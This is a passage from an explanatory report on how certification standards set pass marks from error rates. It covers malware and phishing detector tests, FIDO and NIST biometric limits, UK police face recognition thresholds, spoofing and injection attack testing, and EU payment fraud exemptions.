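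VB100, Virus Bulletin's certification for malware detectors, originally required a product to detect every sample on the WildList, a list of malware that researchers had found spreading among users, and to raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. An absolute requirement like this can work for a fixed list because the tester can try every item, whereas no tester can try every message covered by "the filter MUST block spam". But vendors could also prepare for a fixed list, and passing was little evidence of how well a product detected malware that was not on it.

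Virus Bulletin later replaced the absolute rule with rates. In recent years, a product has passed if it missed no more than 0.5% of the malware samples and flagged no more than 0.01% of the clean files. With 100,000 clean files, that allows ten false alarms. The limit on false alarms is fifty times stricter than the limit on misses, which makes sense for a program that scans whole disks. A computer may hold several hundred thousand files and no malware, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce thousands of alarms, and could disable the machine if a flagged file belonged to the operating system.

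VB100's pass mark of 99.5% for malware and AV-Comparatives' pass mark of 85% for phishing cannot be compared directly, because they apply to different kinds of test set. VB100 uses files that the tester has collected and can keep, while AV-Comparatives uses live pages that may be only hours old. The higher mark for malware therefore does not show that products detect malware better than phishing.

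### A detection rate needs a time

Unlike a malicious file, which stays malicious, a phishing page may disappear within hours. According to a summary of the Google Online Security Blog's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection*, Google introduced real-time checks partly to catch threats that exist for less than 10 minutes, which the local list missed. Whole phishing campaigns last longer, and *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest and colleagues, 2020) found that the average one took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. That measurement is old, and recent public figures on how quickly products block new pages are scarce.

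A hypothetical example shows how much the time of the test can matter. Product A recognises 60% of phishing pages as soon as they go live and never catches the rest. Product B blocks no pages for the first four hours, until they are added to its list, and then blocks all of them. Every page stays up for eight hours, and three quarters of the victims arrive in the first four.

| | Detection rate one hour after launch | Detection rate five hours after launch | Share of victims protected |
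|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Product B | 0% | 100% | 25% |

A laboratory that tests after five hours would give B a perfect score, although A protects more than twice as many people. A late test is even more misleading with real pages, because they vary in how long they last. AMTSO's rule against counting dead pages is fair to the products, but it means that a test five hours after launch leaves out pages that lasted less than five hours, including the briefest attacks, which a list is most likely to miss.

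A requirement could avoid this by setting a time limit, for example that a product must block 80% of phishing pages within 30 minutes of launch. The tester then has to know when each page went live. For a real attack, the tester usually knows only when somebody found the page, which may already have been running for hours. A tester who uses an imitation page knows exactly when it launched, but faces the reputation problem described above. AMTSO suggests that testers can report an imitation page to the services that security companies use to share information, and then time how long each product takes to react. This measures how quickly a warning spreads after someone reports the page, but not how long it takes for anyone to notice the page.

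### When a harmless site is on the list

A false positive in a spam filter usually affects one message, whereas a false positive on a list of dangerous sites affects everyone who tries to visit the site. If a shop with 10,000 visitors a day is listed by mistake for one day, that is one error if testers count sites but 10,000 if they count visits. The error rate per site may be tiny even though the shop loses nearly all its customers. Matomo, which makes web analytics software, tells its users that wrong warnings are more likely for new websites and for those on cheap shared hosting, where many unrelated sites share an IP address. If this is right, the mistakes disproportionately affect small businesses, and a test for false alarms on well-known banking sites will tend to miss them.

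A limit on the error rate does not help a site that is already on the list, so its owner needs a way to appeal. The owner can prove control of the site through Search Console, Google's service for website owners, and request a review. Google's guidance has only estimated the usual wait, at about a day for phishing and a few days for malware. The Safe Browsing terms bind developers to the thirty-minute rule but set no deadline for Google's reviews. The email blocklist rules are stricter on this point because they set a seven-day limit.

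A standard could require such a deadline without settling what counts as a dangerous page, and an auditor could check it from the dates of the requests and replies. A deadline alone would be a poor target, however, because an operator could meet it by approving or refusing every request. Reviewers can also make mistakes, for example when criminals hide the harmful part of a page before asking for a review. An auditor would therefore also have to re-examine a sample of the decisions and count the wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

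## How do biometric standards turn error rates into a pass or a fail?

Biometric components recognise people by their fingerprints, faces, eyes or voices. They are easier to test than phishing detectors because the tester recruits the people, knows who each one is, and has access to them for longer than to phishing sites, which can go offline after a few hours. Standards writers can therefore limit each kind of error, specify how to measure it and fail products that exceed the limit.

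The ISO/IEC 19795 family of standards covers how to measure biometric performance. Part 1 sets out the general method but, like AMTSO's standard for testers, has no pass mark. Other organisations add one. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that promotes login without passwords. Version 4.1 of its certification rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), specifies what a fingerprint reader or face matcher has to achieve in an accredited laboratory.

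### Attempts and transactions

Someone unlocking a phone may have to touch the sensor more than once. ISO/IEC 19795-1 therefore distinguishes an attempt, in which the person presents a finger or face for comparison with a stored reference, from a transaction, the series of attempts that ends when the system accepts or rejects the person. Comparisons and transactions have different error rates:

| | Right person refused | Wrong person accepted |
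|---|---|---|
| One comparison | False non-match rate | False match rate |
| Whole transaction | False reject rate | False accept rate |

Error rates can differ greatly depending on whether a trial is a single attempt or a whole transaction. Suppose a matcher rejects the right person in 10% of attempts and accepts the wrong person in 0.01%, and a transaction allows three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the false reject rate per transaction falls to 0.1%, while the false accept rate rises to about 0.03%. In practice the attempts are not independent. Someone with worn fingertips is likely to fail all three times, so the real false reject rate will be higher than 0.1%.

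FIDO sets its error-rate limits per transaction and lets the vendor decide how many attempts a transaction allows, though it recommends that a transaction last no more than 30 seconds. The same definition of a transaction applies to both false rejects and false accepts, so a vendor who allows more attempts to reduce false rejects also gives impostors more chances.

Sometimes the sensor fails to capture a usable sample at all. If a transaction has one attempt and capture fails in a share *c* of them, then

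false reject rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × false non-match rate

false accept rate = (1 − *c*) × false match rate.

FIDO counts a transaction as a false reject if capture fails on every attempt. A matcher with a false non-match rate of 4% and a sensor that fails 2% of the time would therefore have a combined false reject rate of 5.9%, which is too high for a 5% limit. If failed captures didn't count, a vendor could make the sensor refuse every imperfect sample and report almost no false rejects. For false accepts, the laboratory uses only samples that the sensor has already captured, which makes the measured rate slightly higher than it would be if failed captures counted as rejected impostors.

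Neither rate counts people for whom the system cannot create a stored reference. If three tries fail, the laboratory enrols an additional person. FIDO's certification levels set no limit on how often this may happen, so a fingerprint reader that some people cannot use could still pass.

### FIDO's limits and how the laboratory applies them

FIDO has four levels for components used to log in. BioLevels 2 and 2+ have stricter limits than 1 and 1+ on deliberate attacks such as fake fingers. According to FIDO's table, the limits on ordinary errors depend only on whether the level has a plus:

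| | BioLevels 1 and 2 | BioLevels 1+ and 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of test subjects | 25 | 245 |
| False accepts in the laboratory | 1% | 0.01% |
| False rejects in the laboratory | 7% | 5% |
| Vendor's own evidence for 0.01% false accepts and 5% false rejects | Mandatory | Optional |

Each test subject enrols and then makes ten transactions against their own reference, with variations in conditions such as lighting or finger pressure. These transactions give the false reject rate. The laboratory then compares each stored sample with every other subject's reference to get the false accept rate. With 245 subjects, the 2,450 transactions can yield 597,800 comparisons between different people.

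The vendor chooses the threshold, but must use the same one for both error rates and keep it fixed throughout the test. Without this rule, a vendor could measure false accepts at a strict setting and false rejects at a lenient one, then advertise two rates that no customer could get at the same time. FIDO does not need to prescribe a threshold because the limits on the two error rates already rule out thresholds that are far too strict or too lenient, and scores from different products are not comparable anyway.

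A component passes only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate, and not just the measured rate, is below the limit. The laboratory calculates this bound by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new group of test subjects at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and then draws from their comparisons and transactions in the same way. It calculates the error rate for this simulated test and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The bound is the value that 80% of the resulting error rates fall below. Errors cluster because some people are easier to confuse than others, and redrawing people as well as individual comparisons accounts for this.

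FIDO Alliance simulated a test with 298,900 comparisons between different people. With 23 false accepts, the measured rate was about 1 in 13,000, and the upper bound at 80% confidence was 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. A component with 30 false accepts would fail, although its measured rate is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the bound would reach the limit with 17 false accepts. FIDO's choice of 80% is fairly lenient, since a component whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one test in five. FIDO expects vendors to aim for error rates much lower than the limits, so that they don't fail by bad luck.

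The false reject limit applies under fairly favourable conditions. The test subjects must be familiar with the product and motivated to succeed. The laboratory does not have to test every environment that might increase false rejects, so a fingerprint reader that passes at 5% may reject its owner more often on a wet day.

### A claim that the laboratory cannot confirm

Twenty-five people form only 300 different pairs, too few for a laboratory to show a false accept rate of 0.01%. At BioLevels 1 and 2, FIDO therefore adds documented self-attestation. The vendor must run its own test with at least 245 subjects, using the same system at the same threshold and following FIDO's procedures. It then gives the laboratory a report supporting a false accept rate of at most 0.01%, with no more than 5% false rejects.

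The laboratory checks the report and compares the claim with its own results. The average false accept rate in its bootstrap must not exceed the rate the vendor claims. This check will expose a wildly false claim but can easily miss a moderately false one. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed rate, and that repeated comparisons of the same two people always give the same result. The 300 pairs then have a 74% chance of producing no false accepts, which would leave the laboratory with no evidence against the claim.

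The evidence for the 0.01% figure at these levels therefore comes mainly from the vendor. It is stronger than an unsupported claim because FIDO prescribes the method and someone independent reads the report. But the vendor recruits the test subjects, and FIDO warns that a vendor's employees may differ significantly from the people who will use the product.

Version 4.1 also contradicts itself about which levels need a laboratory result of 0.01%, although its listed changes include fixing inconsistencies between the levels. The table requires 0.01% for BioLevels 1+ and 2+, but the section on false accepts requires it for 2 and 2+, and only 1% for 1 and 1+. FIDO almost certainly intended the table's version, because the other would require a BioLevel 2 product to show 0.01% with 25 people. By FIDO's own calculation, a test of that size supports only 0.54%, even with no false accepts. Still,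 a vendor whose product had an upper bound of 0.9% could cite a SHALL requirement in the section on false accepts to claim that it meets the false accept limit for BioLevel 1+.

### How the limits moved

FIDO's revision history shows that some of these limits were negotiable. A draft from April 2017 introduced a 3% limit on false rejects, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) kept it, along with a single certification level that required false accepts below 0.01%. Version 2.0 raised the false reject limit to 5% in August 2020. The revision entry reads "Change FRR to 5%" and gives no reason. An example in version 4.1 still uses 3%.

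The two limits may not be directly comparable, because version 2.0 also changed the definitions of attempts and transactions. In 2019 a transaction could have at most five attempts, whereas version 4.1 lets the vendor choose the number. A product could go from failing to passing because the limit changed, the trial changed, or both.

In 2022 FIDO replaced the single level with the BioLevels, and the levels without a plus now allow 7% false rejects. FIDO seems to have chosen that limit because a small test can demonstrate it. If 25 people each make one transaction and the system rejects none of them, FIDO's formula puts the upper bound on the false reject rate at 6.4%, which is low enough to demonstrate 7% but not 5%.

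FIDO was less flexible about false accepts than about false rejects. It still requires a false accept rate of 0.01% at every level, though at the cheaper levels it now accepts the vendor's evidence that a product meets this requirement. Being stricter about false accepts is reasonable for a login system, since a false reject usually delays the owner by a few seconds, while a false accept may let a stranger in.

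### The same number in the US federal guidelines

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) tells US federal agencies how to handle people logging in to government services. The current revision requires a false match rate of "one in 10000 or better for all demographic groups". The limit used to be 1 in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and a closer fit with other standards, such as FIDO's.

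NIST's limit only partly matches FIDO's, because NIST limits false matches and FIDO limits false accepts. If a product allows five attempts per transaction, each with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, its false accept rate could be close to 1 in 2,000, which would meet NIST's limit but fail FIDO's. A standard that adopts an error rate from another standard therefore also needs to adopt its definition of a trial.

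Temoshok and colleagues write that the system "SHOULD demonstrate" a false non-match rate below 5%, so an agency with a good reason could use a matcher that refuses many more people. The agency must always offer an alternative to biometrics, which limits the harm from false non-matches. It may also use biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so a stranger whose face happens to match would still need the owner's phone. Temoshok and colleagues impose this restriction partly because biometric comparison is probabilistic, while the other ways of proving identity are deterministic.

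The guidelines don't specify how confident a tester must be that the false match rate is low enough. In comments NIST collected on the draft in 2023, the Biometrics Security iTC, an expert group that develops security tests for biometric products, asked NIST to add "with adequate confidence level". The final text omits these words but requires testing in accordance with ISO/IEC 19795-1, which the iTC said calls for a confidence level. Two laboratories could still choose different levels and disagree about whether the same product conforms.

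### Limits for each group

An average error rate over all users can hide much higher rates for some of them. The iTC objected to a draft requirement for "similar performance" across demographic groups because nobody had established what that meant. It wanted NIST to write SHOULD instead of SHALL until ISO and IEC finished Part 10 of ISO/IEC 19795, which covers how to measure differences between groups. NIST kept SHALL, but the final text sets a limit that every group must meet, which is easier to verify than similarity.

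The groups "SHALL include sex and skin tone when these factors affect biometric performance". This condition is awkward because a vendor has to test the groups to find out whether it applies. NIST does not require vendors to consider age.

Part 10, which ISO and IEC published in 2024, offers several ways to measure differences between demographic groups. FIDO uses one of them in an optional evaluation for products tested on at least 245 people. To pass, a product must have a false reject rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. A group may have little more than 50 people, and a product could easily exceed 5% in one of them by chance, so FIDO used simulations to choose a benchmark that would keep the risk of wrongly finding a difference below 5%.

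Under this cap, a face matcher could pass even if it wrongly rejects 1% of people with light skin and 5.9% of people with dark skin. The cap also applies only to false rejects, whereas NIST's limit for each group applies only to false matches, so a product with every FIDO certificate could still exceed that limit.

FIDO's laboratory test is also too small to check NIST's rule. If 245 people divide equally into three skin-tone groups, each group has about 82 members, or some 3,300 pairs. Even if a group had no false accepts, the 80% upper confidence bound on its false accept rate would be about 0.05%, five times NIST's limit. Adding pairs from different groups would not help much, because software more easily confuses people of the same sex, age and ethnicity.

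Testers comparing groups also have to decide what to hold constant. They could adjust the threshold for each group until all have the same false match rate, and then compare the false non-match rates. Patrick Grother, who co-wrote NIST's 2017 face recognition test plan, has argued for reporting results at a fixed threshold instead, because a system in use normally applies one threshold to everyone. Temoshok and colleagues also require a fixed threshold, because "it is not feasible to change the threshold for each demographic".

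### A threshold that police raised and then lowered

A test of British police software shows how much this choice matters. UK police search for unknown suspects among about 19 million custody photographs, and according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 such searches a month. The software compares one photograph with the whole collection and can list everyone who scores above a threshold. A wrong match, or false positive, can make an innocent person a suspect.

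The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) followed ISO/IEC 19795-1 and tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. It made 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it. In the table, a false positive is a search for an absent person that returned at least one candidate. The last three columns classify searches by the person in the submitted photograph.

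| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people produced false positives more than 100 times as often as searches for White people. A tester could instead have set a separate threshold for each group, so that both had a false positive rate of 2.4%. The threshold for White people would then be 0.75, and the software would find the right person 99.1% of the time. The threshold for Black people would be between 0.80 and 0.85, and the software would find the right person between 96.8% and 99.2% of the time. The tester would report at most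 a small difference between the groups, and would miss the large difference in false positives that occurs when police use one threshold for everybody. This strongly supports Grother's position, at least where the aim is to predict what happens in use.

The last column also shows a weakness in how FIDO groups people by gender and skin tone separately. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, and this difference is hidden in the figures for all women and for all Black people.

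Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

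That fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost, because the figures do not separate right candidates from wrong ones. On the laboratory's photographs, 92% of searches still found the right person at a threshold of 0.90, which suggests that many of the lost leads could have been false. But most of those photographs were good. Images from security cameras may be blurred or badly lit and get lower scores even when the match is right, so the higher threshold may have removed many more correct matches in practice. To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of searches at both thresholds and record which candidates were right.

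The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which was the case for false positives at 0.85. This criterion is easier to meet with a smaller test, which would produce fewer significant differences. FIDO's limit on false accepts is harder to meet with a smaller test, because the upper bound on the error rate is higher.

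The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every candidate, and by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

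ISO/IEC 19795-1 did not stop the police from lowering the threshold again, because the standard covers the test and not the later use of the software. A similar gap exists for live face recognition, which scans passers-by. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted a recommended threshold of 0.64, while some police systems use 0.6. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. Any error limit in those laws would have to apply at the threshold the police actually use, and the laws would have to require a new test whenever the police change it.

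## How do standards set limits when someone is trying to defeat the component?

FIDO's false accept rate comes from a test in which nobody tries to fool the product. The FIDO Alliance calls the test subjects zero-effort impostors and warns that the rate "does not provide any information" about how a product handles a dedicated attack.

An attacker can hold up a good photograph of a phone's owner, which shows the matcher the features it checks for. A matcher that mistakes only one stranger in 10,000 for the owner may therefore still accept the photograph nearly every time. Biometric features are also easy to copy, since, as Temoshok and colleagues point out, an attacker can photograph a face or lift fingerprints from objects the owner has touched. This is another reason they require agencies to combine biometrics with a physical device.

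### Why laboratories score each kind of fake separately

In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake, such as a gelatin finger, a mask or a video on a screen. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover how to detect such attacks. Part 3 covers how to test the detection but sets no pass mark. For the detector alone, it defines two error rates, the share of attacks the detector classifies as real people and the share of real people it classifies as attacks. For a whole login system, the main figure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks in which the fake both gets past the detector and matches the owner.

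Laboratories calculate this rate separately for each attack class, meaning all the fakes made by the same method. Gelatin fingers made with the same recipe form one class, even if they copy different people's fingerprints, and a different recipe makes a different class. An average over all classes would mislead because the attacker chooses the method. Suppose a laboratory tests 14 classes equally often, and a product stops every fake in 12 of them and accepts every fake in the other two. Its average attack success rate is 14.3%, which would meet a 15% limit, but anyone who uses a fake from either of the two weak classes gets in every time.

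Products seem to differ in which fakes they catch. In 2023, NIST tested 82 face attack detectors against nine types of attack. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that ten developers each came first in at least one category. Some of that variety arises because NIST scored each type of attack in more than one way, which increased the number of categories.

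### FIDO's limits

For its current certification, FIDO requires the laboratory to choose six simpler attack classes and eight harder ones, four of which must be tailored to the product's technology. The laboratory enrols 15 people, makes one fake of each person for each class (210 in all) and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 trials per class. BioLevels 1 and 1+ allow the fakes to succeed in up to 15% of the trials in each class, or 22 trials, and BioLevels 2 and 2+ allow up to 7%, or 10 trials.

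FIDO also certifies software that checks identity remotely by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. This software must meet the 7% limit in every class and a 4% limit across all classes combined. The overall limit reduces the number of successful attacks allowed in the 2,100 trials to about 84, from the 140 that the class limits alone would allow.

Any product would look good against a badly made fake, so the laboratory must check each fake, for example by showing that it fools a similar system with no attack detection. The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes for making the fakes well before the test. A pass is therefore evidence of how the product handles fakes that the vendor had time to prepare for.

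FIDO applies these limits to the measured rate, whereas it applies its limits on ordinary errors to a confidence bound. If a product's true acceptance rate for one class of fakes is 10%, it has about an 11% chance of accepting no more than 10 in 150 trials and so meeting the 7% limit. Passing the whole test is harder because the product must meet the limit in all 14 classes. A product that accepts 5% of the fakes in every class would pass only about 14% of the time, and one that accepts 3% would pass about 92% of the time. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but ten tries with the same fake are not.

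The limits changed considerably between 2018 and 2021:

| Date | Simpler and harder classes | Maximum success rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 6 and 4 | 20% in five of the simpler and three of the harder classes, 50% in the others |
| August 2020 | 6 and 6 | 7% in every class |
| September 2021 | 6 and 8 | 15% or 7% in every class, depending on the level |

The FIDO Alliance's 2018 rule, kept in the 2019 version, tolerated one weak class at each level of difficulty. An attacker who found it could succeed almost half the time. Version 2.0 removed this exception and relaxed the limit on false rejects. No reason appears in the revision history, but the two changes are consistent with each other because a stricter attack detector usually rejects more real users. In 2021 FIDO added the easier 15% level and cut the number of people enrolled for the attack test from 25 to 15.

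### Should the limit be zero?

NIST went through a similar argument while revising its Digital Identity Guidelines. The previous revision recommended that at least 90% of attacks of each type should fail. The 2024 draft lowered that figure to 85%.

FaceTec, which sells face verification software, called the 15% limit "effectively meaningless" in *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*. An attacker who finds a fake that works will keep using it, so attacks will have a much higher success rate in real use than in the laboratory. FaceTec asked NIST to require a rate of 0.0.

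FaceTec has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but its description of attackers is sound. Scoring each class separately only partly solves the problem, because fakes within a class also vary. The 22 successes that FIDO allows at its lower levels could all come from three of the 15 fakes, two of which worked every time. A criminal who made one of those two could reliably get into the account of the person it imitates.

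The proposed rule of zero is less convincing than the criticism behind it, because no test can show that the true rate is zero. Even if all 150 trials were independent and every attack failed, the true success rate could be as high as 2% at 95% confidence. The rule would also make the result depend heavily on how hard the laboratory tried, giving vendors a reason to choose a laboratory that wouldn't try very hard.

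Another objection, submitted to NIST in a 2020 comment on the previous revision, was that a limit on successful attacks means little without a matching limit on wrongly rejected users. The proposed limits were 0.1% for attacks and 5% for false non-matches, measured over at least 1,000 tests. The objection is hard to dispute, since a detector that rejects everybody also rejects every fake. FIDO largely avoids the problem by testing attacks at the vendor's fixed operating point and limiting false rejects too.

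ISO and IEC responded to the same concern in 2023, when they revised ISO/IEC 30107-3. As Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains, the revision introduced a measure that combines the attack success rate with the false reject rate. A vendor can't improve this figure just by making the detector reject everyone. But like accuracy, it doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, so a requirement with a separate limit for each is more informative.

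### What NIST chose

NIST settled on a limit of 7%, half the draft figure, but how binding it is depends on the task. SP 800-63B-4 covers logging in to an existing account, and its companion volume, SP 800-63A-4, covers identity proofing, in which a new applicant shows who they are.

| | Logging in | Remote identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect presentation attacks | SHALL for faces, SHOULD for irises and fingerprints | SHALL |
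| Attack success rate below 7% | SHOULD | SHALL |
| Test attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | SHOULD | SHALL |
| Limit on false non-matches | SHOULD be below 5% | SHALL be 1% or lower |

The draft did not require the ISO test for identity proofing, and FaceTec had asked for it. For logging in, NIST instead weakened the draft's testing requirement from a SHALL to a SHOULD. An agency with a good reason could therefore use a fingerprint reader with no attack detection.

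Unlike FIDO, neither volume sets the number or difficulty of attack classes, so two laboratories could both report attack success rates below 7% after trying very different fakes. NIST's limits on wrongly rejected users cover only false non-matches. If the attack detector mistakes a real applicant for a fake and stops the process before any comparison, that rejection need not count toward the limit, whereas a false reject rate would include it.

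### A limit on tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

FIDO uses this formula for a different purpose. Some products let the owner enrol several fingers and log in with any of them, so a stranger's finger could accidentally match any of them. FIDO requires the combined false accept rate to stay at or below 1 in 10,000. A vendor that has shown a rate of 1 in 25,000 for one finger can therefore allow two fingers, and a vendor that has shown 1 in 50,000 can allow five.

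The formula matters more for attacks because the success rates are so much higher. With *p* at 7%, the highest rate that FIDO's stricter levels allow, it gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

A 7% limit on the attack success rate gives little protection unless the standard also limits the number of tries. FIDO turns off that limit on tries during the attack test so the laboratory can measure the success rate per transaction. In actual use, it requires remote face verification to stop after five transactions. A separate document covers the limit for login devices.

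NIST's rule for logging in allows five failed biometric tries in a row, or ten if the system has attack detection that meets the guidelines. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and it must turn biometrics off after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with attack detection. If a fake works 7% of the time, the first ten tries give an attacker an even chance of getting in, and the remaining 90 could take as little as 45 minutes. The limit of 100 therefore does little to stop such an attack, although the attacker still needs the owner's device. Agencies may set lower limits.

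These calculations can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If 7% of fakes work every time and the rest never work, the average success rate is still 7%, and five tries with the same fake also succeed only 7% of the time. But an attacker who learns from each rejection, by changing the lighting or making a better mask, may do better than 30%. FIDO's laboratories already log ten tries with each fake, so they could report how many fakes worked at least once in the first five. That would measure the effect of repeating the same fake without assuming that the tries are independent, though it would not show how much a persistent attacker gains by adapting.

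A limit on tries per account also doesn't stop someone who attacks many accounts. At a 7% success rate, one try on each of 1,000 accounts would produce about 70 successes, and no account would record more than one failure. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing biometrics on the user's device partly because a central service makes such large-scale attacks easier.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

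All the limits above cover fakes shown to a sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's data with a prepared image or video before the system analyses it. On a computer, the attacker may only need to install a virtual camera, a program that an app or website treats as a real webcam, and feed it a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the victim. A product could stop every mask and photograph in an ISO/IEC 30107-3 test and still accept the injected video, because the test doesn't include injection attacks.

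A certificate covers only the attack classes in the test its holder passed. FIDO added deepfake videos to its attack classes in August 2023, so earlier certificates don't show that a product resists them. The added class covers only videos shown to a camera, not video injected into the system in place of the camera's feed. For injected video, FIDO requires vendors of remote face verification to document their protections, and the laboratory checks only the documentation. FIDO has said that later versions may include attempts to defeat the protections.

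In 2024, Europe's standards body, CEN, published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing defences against injection attacks. A working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), describes the European document as its basis. The original proposal for the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), has a pass rule that, unlike FIDO's, sets no permitted success rate for attacks. If the evaluator gets one attack through and can repeat it, the product has a vulnerability, and the result depends on how difficult the attack was.

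The evaluator rates an attack's difficulty in points, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access it needed. An attack with 30 to 39 points counts as "substantial", and one with 40 or more as "high". A product fails if a successful attack is rated at or below the level of its evaluation. At the substantial level, a product fails if a repeatable attack is worth 35 points, but it can still pass if the attack is worth 41, which is treated as a "residual risk". The evaluator must try at least ten kinds of injected sample at this level, including some that the product's security documents do not list, and spend 25 person-days on the evaluation. The laboratory must also run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the proposal recommends that the product wrongly reject no more than 15% of them.

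This rule suits injection better than a percentage would. A working injection attack is largely software, so the attacker can easily repeat it, and the evaluator's success rate, whether 3% or 10%, is a poor guide to the eventual damage. The rule also accounts for FaceTec's point that attackers reuse what works, without requiring a product to resist every conceivable attack. Its weakness is that the result depends on the evaluator's skill, and a product may pass only because 25 days were not enough to find a working attack.

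The points can also go out of date, and a note in the proposal acknowledges that an attack's level can vary over time. Suppose an attack scores 41 because it took several experts more than 25 days with custom-built equipment. If someone then publishes a program that lets one moderately skilled person do the same in less than a week on an ordinary laptop, the score could fall to about 10. The same product, with its certificate unchanged, would now fail the evaluation it passed.

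NIST's current guidelines also address injection. For logins, they recommend (SHOULD) that a system check the integrity of the sensor and the device it belongs to. FaceTec had asked for this to be a requirement (SHALL). The only mandatory part is that a central service, if it does the comparison, must authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample.

Requirements like these are slow to reach services that are already certified. NIST published the guidelines in July 2025. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against them, released its criteria for identity proofing in March 2026 and its criteria for logging in a few months later. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the new criteria cover injection attacks, but that certificates under the old revision remain valid and their holders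 can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch to the new criteria. A service that passed under the old criteria just before the change could therefore keep its certificate until 2029 without being assessed against the new ones.

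## How do payment rules regulate fraud detection without specifying the detector?

Banks can find out that their fraud detectors have failed without laboratory tests, because customers complain when money disappears from their accounts. European Union law makes use of this by letting a payment provider (a bank or other firm that handles payments) skip a security check as long as its actual fraud rate stays low. Other payment rules require monitoring procedures, cap the number of disputed payments, or make the provider repay victims, but none of these rules limits the detector's own error rates.

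### The EU exemption for low-risk payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, governs how payment providers confirm that the person making a payment is the account holder. Providers must normally use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of the following: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. This stops many thieves but also delays honest buyers, some of whom abandon the purchase.

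Article 18 therefore lets a provider skip the strong check for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, under three conditions:

1. The payment is no larger than a set amount.
2. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than the reference rate for that amount.
3. The provider's real-time analysis finds none of six warning signs, which include abnormal spending, malware and a known fraud scenario.

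The reference rates become stricter as the amount rises:

| Payments up to | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Above €500 this exemption is not available.

The regulation does require the detector to give each payment a risk score that takes account of, among other things, the customer's past spending and the locations of payer and payee. But the provider chooses the method, the weights and the threshold. The third condition would be weak on its own, since a detector that can't recognise malware will never find any. The second condition penalises a poor detector, because the fraud it misses raises the provider's fraud rate.

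Elsewhere in the same regulation, the European Commission requires fingerprint readers and face matchers to have "a very low probability" of accepting the wrong person. It gives no figure, so an auditor has no threshold to compare a measured rate with.

### Calculating the rate

The provider calculates a separate rate for cards and for credit transfers, over a rolling period of 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of that type.

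Because the rate is calculated by value, one theft of €400 counts as much as ten thefts of €40. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The total includes both payments that went through the strong check and those the provider exempted.

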